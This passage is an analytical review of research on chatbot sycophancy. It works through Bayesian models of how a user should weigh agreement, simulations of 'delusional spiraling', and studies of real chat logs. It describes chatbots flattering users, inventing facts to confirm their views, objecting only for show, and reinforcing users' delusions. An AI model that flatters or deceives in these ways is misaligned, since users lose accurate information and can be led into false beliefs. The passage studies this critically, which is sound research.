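Suppose the chatbot is equally likely to be impartial or a complete sycophant, and $q$ is 0.9. Agreement would justify a belief of 90% if the user knew the chatbot was impartial, and 50% if she knew it was a complete sycophant. A complete sycophant is twice as likely to agree as an impartial chatbot, so hearing "yes" raises the probability that the chatbot is a sycophant to two-thirds. Her belief should therefore be $\frac{1}{3}(0.9) + \frac{2}{3}(0.5)$, or 63%, as in the table for $s = 0.5$, rather than the 70% that a simple average would give. The informed user in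 the model of Chandra and colleagues reasons this way, inferring the truth of the claim and the sycophancy rate together.

The rate may also depend on how the user words her claim. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) gave six models matched prompts that differed only in which way the user leaned, and compared how often each model took a given side. The models generally followed the user more when she expressed certainty than when she wrote "I think maybe". The questions were moral dilemmas, debates and choices between two answers, none with an agreed solution. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) used factual questions and also found that stated confidence was among the most influential framings. When the user's opinion was wrong, the most influential framing was to present it as shared with the model ("we think the answer is X"), although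 they note that this wording may invite the model to continue a scenario instead of assessing a claim.

Suppose $s$ is 0.2 when our user sounds tentative and 0.6 when she sounds certain. With $q = 0.9$, a "yes" should take her from 60% to 83% if she sounded tentative, but only to 69% if she sounded certain. She knows how she phrased the question, so she can adjust for it. It is less clear whether she should adjust for having mentioned her credentials. Seo and colleagues find that claimed expertise makes little difference, whereas Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, report that models yield more to users who seem expert. Guo, Yan and colleagues challenged models after they had answered, which may explain the difference.

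The worked model also assumes that the chatbot abandons its judgment equally often for right and wrong claims, which is probably too pessimistic. Guo and colleagues sampled each model's answer many times and found that most models were more likely to switch to a new suggestion when their answers had varied. A model is more likely to be unsure when its judgment is wrong, so a right claim should change its answer more often than a wrong one. Seo and colleagues measured the two cases separately. Their models adopted a correct suggestion on about 53% of the questions they would otherwise have missed, but gave up a correct answer when given a wrong suggestion only about 20% of the time.

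Let $s_R$ be the rate at which the chatbot sets aside its judgment to accept a right claim, and $s_W$ the rate for a wrong one. The ratios become

$$\text{agreement: } \frac{q + (1-q)s_R}{(1-q) + q s_W} \qquad \text{disagreement: } \frac{(1-q)(1-s_R)}{q(1-s_W)}$$

With $q = 0.9$, $s_R = 0.53$ and $s_W = 0.2$, agreement raises a user's confidence in her claim from 50% to 77%, almost exactly as a single rate of 0.2 would. The value of an accurate chatbot's agreement depends mainly on how often it endorses false claims it would otherwise reject. Disagreement lowers her confidence to 6%, compared with 10% under the single rate, because the chatbot is less likely to reject a claim that is right. These figures are averages, and agreement is worth very little on a question where the chatbot is guessing.

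### Hedged agreement and strategic objections

Chatbots often give hedged answers such as "you may well be right, though some contracts treat this differently". What the user should infer from the hedge depends on when the chatbot hedges. Suppose $s = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$, and the chatbot hedges 60% of the time when it agrees against its own judgment but only 20% of the time when it agrees sincerely. If the user starts at even odds, a plain "yes" should raise her belief to 74%, and a hedged one should lower it to 42%. If the chatbot hedges equally often in both cases, the hedge is uninformative and either kind of "yes" should raise her belief to 63%.

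The first pattern may not last. If users learn to read a hedged "yes" as a polite "no", a chatbot that gains from being believed has a reason to stop hedging.

Polite openings can be close to boilerplate. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On one test, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. The other three, all Qwen models, almost never conceded in words while keeping a correct answer. A user of OLMo-2 can therefore learn more from its final answer than from its opening.

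Disagreement keeps its full weight as evidence only if the chatbot never objects just to seem independent. But a user who knows that flatterers always agree will take an objection as a sign of independence, which gives flatterers a reason to object occasionally. Hörner and Onuchic cite Prendergast and Stole (1996) and Levy (2004) for models in which an adviser moves away from the listener's prior to protect his reputation. They find that an uninformed adviser can do the same in a one-speaker version of their own model.

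Let the chatbot object regardless of its judgment with probability $d$. The likelihood ratio of disagreement is then

$$\frac{d + (1-s-d)(1-q)}{d + (1-s-d)q}$$

and $s$ no longer cancels. With $q = 0.9$, $s = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$, an objection takes the user from even odds to 23% instead of 10%. If $s$ is 0.8, the same share of empty objections leaves her at 37%, because sincere objections are now so rare that the empty ones make up two-thirds of the total. The user of a very sycophantic chatbot therefore has the most to lose if some of its objections are for show.

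Some models object too much without any such strategy. In Bhalla and Gligorić's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move away from the user's view on debate questions when she expressed certainty.

Training against sycophancy can also make a model stubborn. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took questions that models had answered wrongly and had the user suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's proposed method accepted 65% to 80%. Some refusals were presumably honest, since the models had already judged the question wrongly, but that doesn't explain the gap between the two methods.

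Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found the same side effect when the user supplied evidence. In one test, training a Llama model to stick to its answers cut unwarranted yielding by 33 percentage points but also cut warranted corrections by about 50 points.

### Counting one opinion twice

A chatbot's agreement is not a second opinion if it is only repeating the user. But a user who says "I think I can cancel without a fee" and hears "yes, you can" may feel that two people now hold this view.

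The mistake is harder to spot when the chatbot supplies reasons. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, whose sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, there is a short proof that the exchange is circular. Suppose our user is 60% sure she can cancel and voices that view 60% of the time and the opposite view 40% of the time. An example of someone cancelling for free turns up 80% of the time if the chatbot draws from a world where she is right and 20% of the time if it draws from one where she is wrong. A sycophantic chatbot draws from whichever world she has just described, so she sees a favourable example with probability

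$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

That is exactly how often she would expect one, given her own uncertainty. A favourable example moves her to 86% and an unfavourable one to 27%, so on average she stays at 60%, whether or not she can cancel. If she can't, an unbiased chatbot would have brought her down to 39% on average. The sycophantic one has given her own opinion back to her as evidence, and her final belief depends partly on which view she happened to voice.

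Double counting doesn't require a sycophantic chatbot, however. A user's opinion is evidence, and an impartial adviser should use it. Suppose the user is right about 70% of such clauses. Half the time the chatbot has strong evidence of its own, which points the right way 90% of the time, and half the time it has weak evidence, which does so only 60% of the time. When weak evidence points against her, the odds that she is right are

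$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 1.6$$

or about 61%, so the chatbot should agree with her. When strong evidence points against her, the probability that she is right is only 21%, and it should disagree.

Taking the user's view into account in this way raises the chatbot's accuracy from 75% to 80%. It agrees with 95% of right claims and 55% of wrong ones, the same rates as the chatbot in the table with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$. The user should therefore discount its agreement by the same amount, whether it defers to her out of flattery or for good reason. Its agreement should raise her confidence from 70% to 80%. If she knew that its answers were right 80% of the time and treated it as an independent second opinion, her confidence would rise to 90%, because she would count her own view once in her prior and again in the chatbot's reply.

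The flattering chatbot had strong evidence every time and could have been right 90% of the time, but it wasted that evidence. The impartial chatbot made the best use of the evidence it had, so its shift toward her view isn't sycophancy.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to distinguish using an opinion as evidence from deferring to the user who holds it. They asked models for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. If a model is only using the opinion as evidence, it shouldn't matter much who holds it. For GPT-4o mini, about four-fifths of the total shift also occurred when the third party held the opinion. For a small Llama model, the shift toward the opinion appeared only when the user held it.

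This control is useful but imperfect. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that quoting a third party's view may suggest that the user shares it, in which case some flattery would be mistaken for fair updating. A user may also know more about her own situation than a stranger does, which would justify a larger shift toward her view.

Bhalla and Gligorić attribute any response to the user's tone to social pressure, because the user has added no new facts. That seems too strict, since people who say they are certain may well be right more often than people who say "maybe". Guo and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which yielding is purely sycophantic only if the model had given the same answer every time they sampled it. That definition isn't quite right either, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

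Movement toward the user can also improve answers. In Lee's experiments, a challenge raises accuracy whenever the model's initial accuracy is below $c/(c+k)$, where $c$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it abandons. One Qwen model, when allowed a long reply, corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones. Its initial accuracy of 66% was below the resulting break-even point of 76%, so the challenge made it more accurate.

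### Dismissing agreement that is right

A user who has learned about sycophancy may make the opposite mistake and ignore every "yes", or even take it as a sign that she is wrong. In the worked model, the ratio for agreement is never below 1 as long as the chatbot does at least as well as a coin toss, so agreement should never lower her confidence. With $s = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$, an impartial chatbot would also have given two-thirds of the agreements heard by a user who starts at even odds. A user who starts at 60% and needs to be 70% sure before she cancels would reach 72% after a "yes", so if she dismissed it she would miss a cancellation worth making.

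A user sees only the text of a reply, so she can't tell sincere agreement from sycophantic agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared cases in which a model endorsed a correct claim with cases in which it endorsed a false one although it knew the answer. The replies can look identical, but the model's internal activations differed clearly by its middle layers. When the researchers adjusted the activations to produce more sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement hardly changed. So the two are distinct inside at least some models, though the tests mainly used simple arithmetic and factual statements. But when Ma and colleagues compared yielding to pressure with updating on evidence, they found that the parts of the model behind the two overlapped heavily.

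Frequent agreement doesn't prove sycophancy either. When a user is right 90% of the time, a chatbot with an accuracy of 0.9 will agree with 82% of her claims if it is impartial and 91% if $s = 0.5$. When she is right half the time, the figures are 50% and 75%. The better her judgment, the less she can learn about $s$ from the chatbot's rate of agreement, and the more she has to rely on how it responds to claims she knows are false.

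## What repeated agreement does to beliefs over a long conversation

A user can discount a single "yes" from a sycophantic chatbot, but in a long conversation she may hear dozens, and each reply affects what she says next, which affects the following reply. Chandra and colleagues built their model to find out whether this loop can make a user nearly certain of something false, a process they call delusional spiraling. They report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases. One was an accountant, Eugene Torres, who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe.

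### The conversation round by round

The model has two rival views, one true and one false. Suppose the user's contract does charge a cancellation fee, so the view that she can cancel for free is false. She starts at even odds. Each round then has four steps:

1. She voices one of the two views, choosing at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each one independently favors the true view with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5.
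3. With probability $1-s$, the chatbot truthfully reports one of the two facts, picked at random. With probability $s$, it gives the reply that most raises her belief in the view she has just voiced, even if it has to make the fact up.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts with two new facts.

If the user voices the opposite view in the next round, a sycophantic reply will support that one instead. The chatbot has no information about which view is true and has no goal of convincing her of either.

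Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of $s$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a failure if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false view. They chose the settings arbitrarily, but say the general pattern doesn't depend much on them.

As a rough guide to real chatbots, they cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that puts $s$ between 50% and 70%, which may be too high for this purpose. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that the same study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases but a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

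### A user who believes the chatbot is impartial

The naive user thinks $s$ is zero, so she treats every reply as an honest fact that multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. She reaches 99% belief in the false view once she has heard 12 more replies for it than against it, because $1.5^{12}$ is about 130 and $1.5^{11}$ is only about 86.

This makes her belief a random walk, and we can calculate the failure rates directly. The table gives our figures for 100 rounds. They agree with the rate of 0.5 that Chandra and colleagues report at $s = 1$, and with the rate of 44.5% that Konigsberg (2026) found at $s = 0.8$ after rebuilding the model with 50 rounds in *The Sycophancy Externality*.

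| Sycophancy rate $s$ | Sycophant that can fabricate | Sycophant limited to true facts | Random fabricator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 23% |

Chandra and colleagues included a random fabricator as a control to separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood. In a share $s$ of rounds, it makes up a fact at random, whatever the user has said. The sycophant that can fabricate did significantly more damage than this control at every $s$ above zero. Both mix invented facts with honest ones, but only the sycophant's inventions follow the user's opinion, so a user's early mistake tends to grow.

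We can see when the loop takes over by asking which way the next reply is likely to push her. If she believes the false view with probability $p$, a fabricating sycophant supports it in the next round with probability

$$sp + 0.4(1-s)$$

This is more than one-half when $p$ is above $0.4 + 0.1/s$. At $s = 0.5$, the critical belief is 60%, which she reaches after a single unlucky reply. Above it, further replies tend to move her belief away from the truth. If $s$ is below 1/6, there is no critical belief, and the replies tend to move her back toward the truth however convinced she has become. Failures are still more common than with an impartial chatbot because this correction is weaker. Chandra and colleagues found a significant increase in failures even at $s = 0.1$.

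At $s = 1$ the replies don't depend on the truth, so half of users become sure of one view and half become sure of the other. By the same random-walk calculation, about 74% of users end up convinced of the view they voiced first, and the other 26% of the opposite one. Chandra and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that the opinion a user voices first decides which view the user ends up with.

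### When every fact is true

A company could try to prevent this by forcing its chatbot to cite only real facts. Chandra and colleagues model a factual sycophant, which can't invent facts but still picks whichever of the two facts better supports the user's opinion. The failure rate falls a lot, though it still rises with $s$ and is significantly above the baseline from $s = 0.1$ upward.

Only 40% of the facts support a false view, but in 64% of rounds at least one of the chatbot's two true facts does. A naive user who keeps voicing the false view to a complete sycophant hears support for it in all of those rounds, and she updates as though the chatbot had picked the facts at random. The critical belief is higher than with a fabricating chatbot, at about 71% when $s = 1$ and 92% when $s = 0.5$, and there is no critical belief when $s$ is below about 0.42.

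With ten facts to choose from instead of two, the chatbot could find a true fact that supports a false view in more than 99% of rounds, so requiring it to be factual would hardly protect a naive user.

### A user who knows the chatbot may flatter her

The informed user knows how the sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but doesn't know $s$. She starts by considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about both $s$ and the claim.

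If she knew $s$, she could use the one-answer formula from the previous section with an accuracy of 0.6. At $s = 0.5$, agreement would multiply the odds that her stated view is right by 1.14 and disagreement would multiply them by 2/3, so one disagreement would slightly outweigh three agreements.

Chandra and colleagues found far fewer failures among informed users than among naive ones. When the chatbot could fabricate, the failure rate was significantly above the baseline (the rate at $s = 0$) for $s$ between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined from $s = 0.6$ onward because users could quickly detect such frequent flattery, so they distrusted the chatbot and stayed near even odds. Random fabrication generally did less harm to informed users than sycophantic fabrication, except at $s = 0.8$ and above, where random fabrication was harder to detect.

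Moderate sycophancy is hard to detect. Suppose $s = 0.5$ and the user only ever voices the false view. The chatbot will agree with her 70% of the time. A chatbot with $s = 0.25$ would also agree 70% of the time if that view were true, so she can't tell from the replies which situation she is in, however long the conversation lasts.

She can find out by also voicing the other view. The chatbot with $s = 0.5$ would agree with it 80% of the time, whereas the one with $s = 0.25$ would agree only 55% of the time if her first view were true. But in this model she voices each view in proportion to her belief in it, so the surer she becomes of the false view, the less often she voices the other one and gets the comparison she needs to detect the flattery.

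When informed users talked to the factual sycophant, the failure rate rose with $s$ and was significantly above the baseline at $s = 0.2$ and higher. The factual sycophant misled them more often than the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect when every fact is true.

A second reason is probably that informed users learn more from the factual sycophant. A complete sycophant that can fabricate always agrees, so an informed user learns nothing from its replies and can't become sure of anything because of them. A complete sycophant limited to true facts disagrees whenever both facts are against her. If she knew its rule and started at even odds, one reply would give her about 0.038 bits of information, compared with 0.029 from an impartial chatbot that picks one fact at random. The sycophant's reply depends on both facts, so it partly reveals what they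 are. A user who draws conclusions from real evidence will occasionally be wrong, so a higher failure rate is compatible with better information. To judge the factual chatbot, we would also need to know how often it leads users to the truth.

### How often an ideal Bayesian can go wrong

The title of the paper by Chandra and colleagues says that sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiraling "even in ideal Bayesians". The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* repeats the claim, although the results come from simulations rather than a proof. The naive user is ideal only in the narrow sense that she applies Bayes' rule correctly. Her model of the chatbot is false, and correct updating doesn't protect her from that.

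For a user whose model is correct, we can derive a limit on how often she fails. The derivation is our own and uses a standard result called Ville's inequality. Suppose the false view is, as before, that she can cancel for free. After $t$ rounds, let

$$L_t = \frac{P(\text{replies so far} \mid \text{she can cancel for free})}{P(\text{replies so far} \mid \text{she can't})}$$

where both probabilities are averages over her prior for $s$. Her own remarks don't affect the ratio, because she chooses them from beliefs she already holds. Since she starts at even odds, $L_t$ is also her odds on the false view, and 99% belief means $L_t \geq 99$.

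Now consider the next reply $r$. She can't in fact cancel for free, so if the chatbot's sycophancy rate was drawn from her prior, the reply has probability $P(r \mid \text{she can't})$ given the replies so far. The expected value of the next ratio is

$$\sum_r P(r \mid \text{she can't}) \times L_t\,\frac{P(r \mid \text{she can})}{P(r \mid \text{she can't})} = L_t \sum_r P(r \mid \text{she can}) = L_t$$

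where every probability in the sums also depends on the replies so far. The ratio therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair games. Ville's inequality says that someone who starts with \$1 and can't go into debt has at most one chance in $c$ of ever reaching \$$c$, however long she plays and however she places her bets. So the probability that our user ever becomes 99% sure of the false view is at most

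$$\frac{1}{99} \approx 1\%$$

This limit is an average over her prior for $s$. It holds for both fabricating and factual sycophants, provided she knows which kind she may be facing, and a longer conversation doesn't raise it. If she started with 60% belief in the false view, the limit would be 1.5 in 99.

An impartial chatbot brings a user almost as close to this limit. In an endless conversation with one, she has a $1/1.5^{12}$ chance, about 0.8%, of becoming 99% sure of the false view through bad luck alone. Anyone willing to become 99% sure from imperfect evidence must accept some risk of this kind.

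The limit is consistent with what Chandra and colleagues found for informed users. They claim that sycophancy raises the failure rate above the baseline, and a rate well above a near-zero baseline can still be small. In Konigsberg's simulations, the informed user's failure rate was below 0.2% at every $s$ he tried, though with only 50 rounds and 800 to 1,500 runs for each setting.

The failure rate can exceed 1/99 at a particular $s$ because the limit applies to the average over all the chatbots she thought she might meet. If the chatbot's rate is fixed at 0.4, for instance, she may give its agreement too much weight because she averages over all possible rates, and her odds are then no longer a fair game. She is overcautious with other chatbots, which lowers the average. The failure rate could be above 5% on at most about a fifth of the range of $s$. If she knew $s$ exactly, the 1/99 limit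 would apply at that value too, so any excess comes from her uncertainty about how sycophantic the chatbot is.

The judge in the prosecutor example has less protection because he convicts at 50% belief, so up to half of his convictions can be mistaken. If he required 99%, at most one in a hundred could be. Knowing the sender's rule protects a receiver who waits until she is nearly certain, but not one who acts on weak evidence.

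The results for the naive user don't establish Chandra and colleagues' further claim that their ideal users set an upper limit on how robust real people can be. A real person might know that chatbots flatter, or might change her mind more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, and either would make her harder to mislead than an ideal reasoner with a false model. Resistance to false beliefs isn't enough to show that a user is reasoning well, because someone who ignores the chatbot altogether never spirals but also learns nothing from it.

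A stronger point in the paper's favor is that even a low rate of spiraling would affect many people. The paper quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who observed that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral, so neither behaved much like the informed user in the model.

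### What an informed user passes on

Konigsberg adds a third person, a listener who then talks to the user for ten rounds and takes her statements as honest evidence. He defines contagion as how far the listener's final belief in the truth falls below what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. At $s = 0.8$, contagion is 9.8 percentage points for naive users and 9.4 for informed ones. He concludes that informed users protect themselves but spread nearly as much distortion as naive ones.

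The shortfall also counts information that the user never received. At $s = 1$ the chatbot's replies don't depend on the truth, so by symmetry the listener's average belief is still 50%, where she started, whichever kind of user she talks to. On average she hasn't moved away from the truth, and the entire shortfall is what she would have learned if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot.

That loss is real, but it differs from the harm a naive user does. A naive user who is 99% sure of a falsehood gives listeners consistent evidence for it, while an informed user at even odds gives them noise. Averages hide this difference because naive users convinced of the truth cancel out those convinced of the falsehood. Comparing how many listeners become nearly certain of something false would be a better test of Konigsberg's conclusion.

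Limiting the chatbot to true facts cuts the shortfall to 1.6 points for naive users at $s = 1$. For informed users, Konigsberg couldn't distinguish the shortfall from zero.

### Confidence without progress

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, models a sycophant that is milder because the examples it draws from the user's own hypothesis sometimes go against her. As we saw in the previous section, a user who is 60% sure she can cancel for free stays at 60% on average.

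The average belief stays at 60%, but Batista and Griffiths argue that each user becomes more and more confident as the examples pile up. The examples arrive exactly as often as she expects, given her own uncertainty, so her beliefs develop as if the answer had been drawn at random at the start, with a 60% chance in her favor. In the long run, 60% of such users become certain that they can cancel for free and 40% become certain that they can't, and these percentages are the same whatever the contract's terms. With an unbiased chatbot, nearly all of them would end up with the right answer.

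Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people usually guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

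If somebody guesses "numbers that go up by two", the sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both the guess and the true rule, so it can't show that the guess is too narrow. The sequence 2, 8, 14 fits only the true rule and refutes the guess. The researchers varied which kind of sequence the chatbot gave:

| Chatbot's sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
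| Chosen by the unmodified chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth group used a chatbot with instructions to praise their thinking but none about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones. The results for discovery were less clear, with no statistically significant difference between confirming and contradicting sequences. Participants using the unmodified chatbot found the rule less often than those given contradicting sequences, but this difference was significant only on a one-sided test. The gap between the unmodified chatbot and random sequences was much larger and clearly significant, though that comparison was exploratory.

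Random sequences worked better than ones chosen to contradict the guess, possibly because a contradicting sequence like 2, 8, 14 still goes up in equal steps, so a participant can replace one narrow guess with another. Random even numbers break several narrow rules at once. More people in the random group left without giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group), but that difference is too small to explain the gap in how many people discovered the rule.

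Every sequence in the experiment obeyed the true rule, so the experiment tested the effect of true but selective evidence. The results support the model's central claim that such evidence can raise people's confidence without bringing them nearer to the answer. They are weaker evidence about why the unmodified chatbot chose confirming sequences. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training may have rewarded agreement, or that the chatbot may have treated a guess as a request for a matching example, which needn't involve flattery. The task was also abstract, had low stakes and took about five minutes, so the long-run part of the argument remains untested.

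### Feedback in both directions

Both models give the user a perfect memory for evidence and the chatbot no memory at all. Later work changes one or the other.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, let the user's belief drift back toward its usual level when nothing reinforces it. If $x$ is the logarithm of her odds on the false view and she has no lean of her own, their equation is

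$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - 2r\sinh x$$

The term $2r\sinh x$ pulls her belief back toward even odds, and $ax$ pushes it further in the direction she already leans. The feedback strength $a$ is how strongly the chatbot echoes her multiplied by how much she likes being flattered.

The outcome changes abruptly at $a = 2r$. Below this threshold, she returns to even odds wherever she starts. Above it, even odds become unstable and she settles into one of two opposite beliefs. Solving the equation with $2r = 1$ puts these beliefs at about 84% or 16% when $a = 1.5$, and about 90% or 10% when $a = 2$. The threshold resembles the critical value of $s$ in the model of Chandra and colleagues, but the resulting beliefs are less extreme. To hold her at 99%, $a$ would have to be nearly 11.

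Ghosh and colleagues also ask what would free her from the false belief. Outside evidence has to exceed a certain strength, because weaker evidence moves her only slightly and the feedback then holds her there. In our example, the strength needed nearly triples when $a$ rises from 1.5 to 2. It is therefore much easier to correct her early than after she has come to rely on the chatbot's approval.

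The model is purely theoretical. Ghosh and colleagues chose its parameters for illustration and didn't fit them to any conversations. They also describe a user below the threshold as a rational Bayesian, but a Bayesian wouldn't drift back to even odds just because time had passed.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fit a two-way model to real conversations, using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study of the same group, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages.

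Mehta and colleagues had a language model label each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. It labeled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as doing so. In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with each turn. They estimated separately how much each side influences the other and itself. The strengths and average effects below are in log-odds, where an increase of 1.09 triples the odds that a message is delusional.

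| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average effect over the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a very strong effect on the chatbot, but most of that effect was gone within two turns. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker and lasted longer. The statistical model fit the data significantly worse without this influence, which counts against the idea that these chatbots only echoed what their users already thought. On average, though, the largest effect by far was the chatbot's influence on itself, meaning that once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue.

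These estimates show that one side's messages help to predict the other's, but not that one causes the other, because something outside the conversation, such as a user's worsening health, could affect both. The labelling may also exaggerate short-term influence. The language model's input for labelling each message included the three before it, so an obviously delusional message could have affected the labels of the next three. Since everyone in the sample had experienced delusions, we can't use the data to estimate how often long conversations end this way. Of the 11 users whose chatbot the researchers could identify, ten had mostly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer chatbots may behave differently.

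If the finding holds, models of sycophancy should also account for a chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier statements. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot immediately supports a user who starts to doubt a false view and voices the true one. A consistent chatbot may instead argue her out of her doubts. Sycophancy could then start a delusion, and consistency could sustain it even after the chatbot has stopped following her opinion.

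Consistency also reduces what a user can learn by asking again. The models of Chandra and colleagues and of Batista and Griffiths supply new evidence in every round, but a chatbot that has read a contract once usually has nothing new to add. Suppose our user is 60% sure that she can cancel without a fee, and the chatbot has an accuracy of 0.8 and a sycophancy rate of 0.5. She asks three times in different words and gets three "yes" answers. Her belief should depend on how those answers are related:

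| How the three answers arise | Belief after three "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| She takes each as new evidence from an impartial chatbot | 99% |
| New evidence each time, with a fresh chance of flattery | 84% |
| One judgment, with a fresh chance of flattery each time | 80% |
| One judgment, and the chatbot either flatters throughout or not at all | 69% |

If the chatbot flatters her in every answer or in none, the second and third answers should make her no surer than the first did. If it has made one judgment but may flatter her in some answers and not in others, repeated agreement gradually shows that the judgment is in her favor. Even then, no number of "yes" answers should make her more than 86% confident, the level that one honest answer would justify.

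## Whether language models behave like the senders in the theory

The cheap-talk results assume that the sender chooses each message for its effect on a reader who understands the sender's incentives. A language model may not choose its messages this way. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by having eight models play an abstract version of the essay game.

### Eight models as senders

Each prompt gave the model the true state to six decimal places, the receiver's payoff, the model's own payoff and its bias $b$, and asked for one short message. One version of the prompt described the payoffs neutrally, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed honest communication. Two more suggested how many intervals to use. The study used 200 states and five biases from 0 to 0.12, and took 39,569 calls in total.

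Four of the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The other four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3.

The researchers measured how much the messages revealed by fitting a decoder, a statistical procedure that estimates the state from the message. A score of 1 means the message identifies which twentieth of the range contains the state, and 0 means babbling. The table shows the averages for the first three prompt versions, excluding Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its replies.

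| Bias $b$ | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

The models typically reported the true state plus $b$ instead of dividing the scale into grades. At $b = 0.12$, for example, an essay of quality 0.50 would get a mark of 0.62. A reader who knows this can subtract 0.12 to recover the true quality. Since adding a constant loses very little information, most of the decline in the table must come from replies that departed from this pattern, perhaps by giving the true figure in some cases and the inflated one in others.

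The ratio of 4.5 makes the practical gap look larger than it is. At $b = 0.12$, the equilibrium grades remove 58% of the user's expected squared error. The models' payoffs imply that their messages remove about 98%, which is only 1.7 times as much.

The advisers' marks carried almost the same information whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty. The paper's title calls these advisers truthful, but that is accurate only for what a well-informed reader can recover from the marks. A reader who took the marks literally would overrate every essay by $b$.

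### Why vagueness didn't pay

At $b = 0.12$, a model that reveals everything has an expected loss of $b^2$, or 0.0144, while one that uses the two equilibrium grades has an expected loss of 0.0496, because the reader's errors add to its loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness lowered their loss.

Vagueness doesn't help the models here because the researchers fitted the decoder to each model's messages after the model had sent them. The decoder was therefore effectively based on the model's rule. A committed sender's rule is likewise known to the receiver, and exact marks are best for that sender at any $b$. In the cheap-talk game, the user has already settled on a way of reading marks, and the chatbot can inflate one essay's mark without changing how the user reads them.

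Adding $b$ is also the best strategy against a reader who believes every number, and it leaves the sender little worse off with a reader who has learned the model's habits. Coarse grades make sense only with a reader who works out the sender's incentives in advance, and the experiment had no such reader. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether models would follow the theory under its own assumptions, but they show that describing a conflict of interest in a prompt isn't enough to make these models vague.

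A sharper test would tell the model that its reader has a fixed habit, such as subtracting $b$ from every number. A model that chose its messages for their effect would then add $2b$. One that still added $b$ would probably be following a simple formula.

### What the models did with a hint

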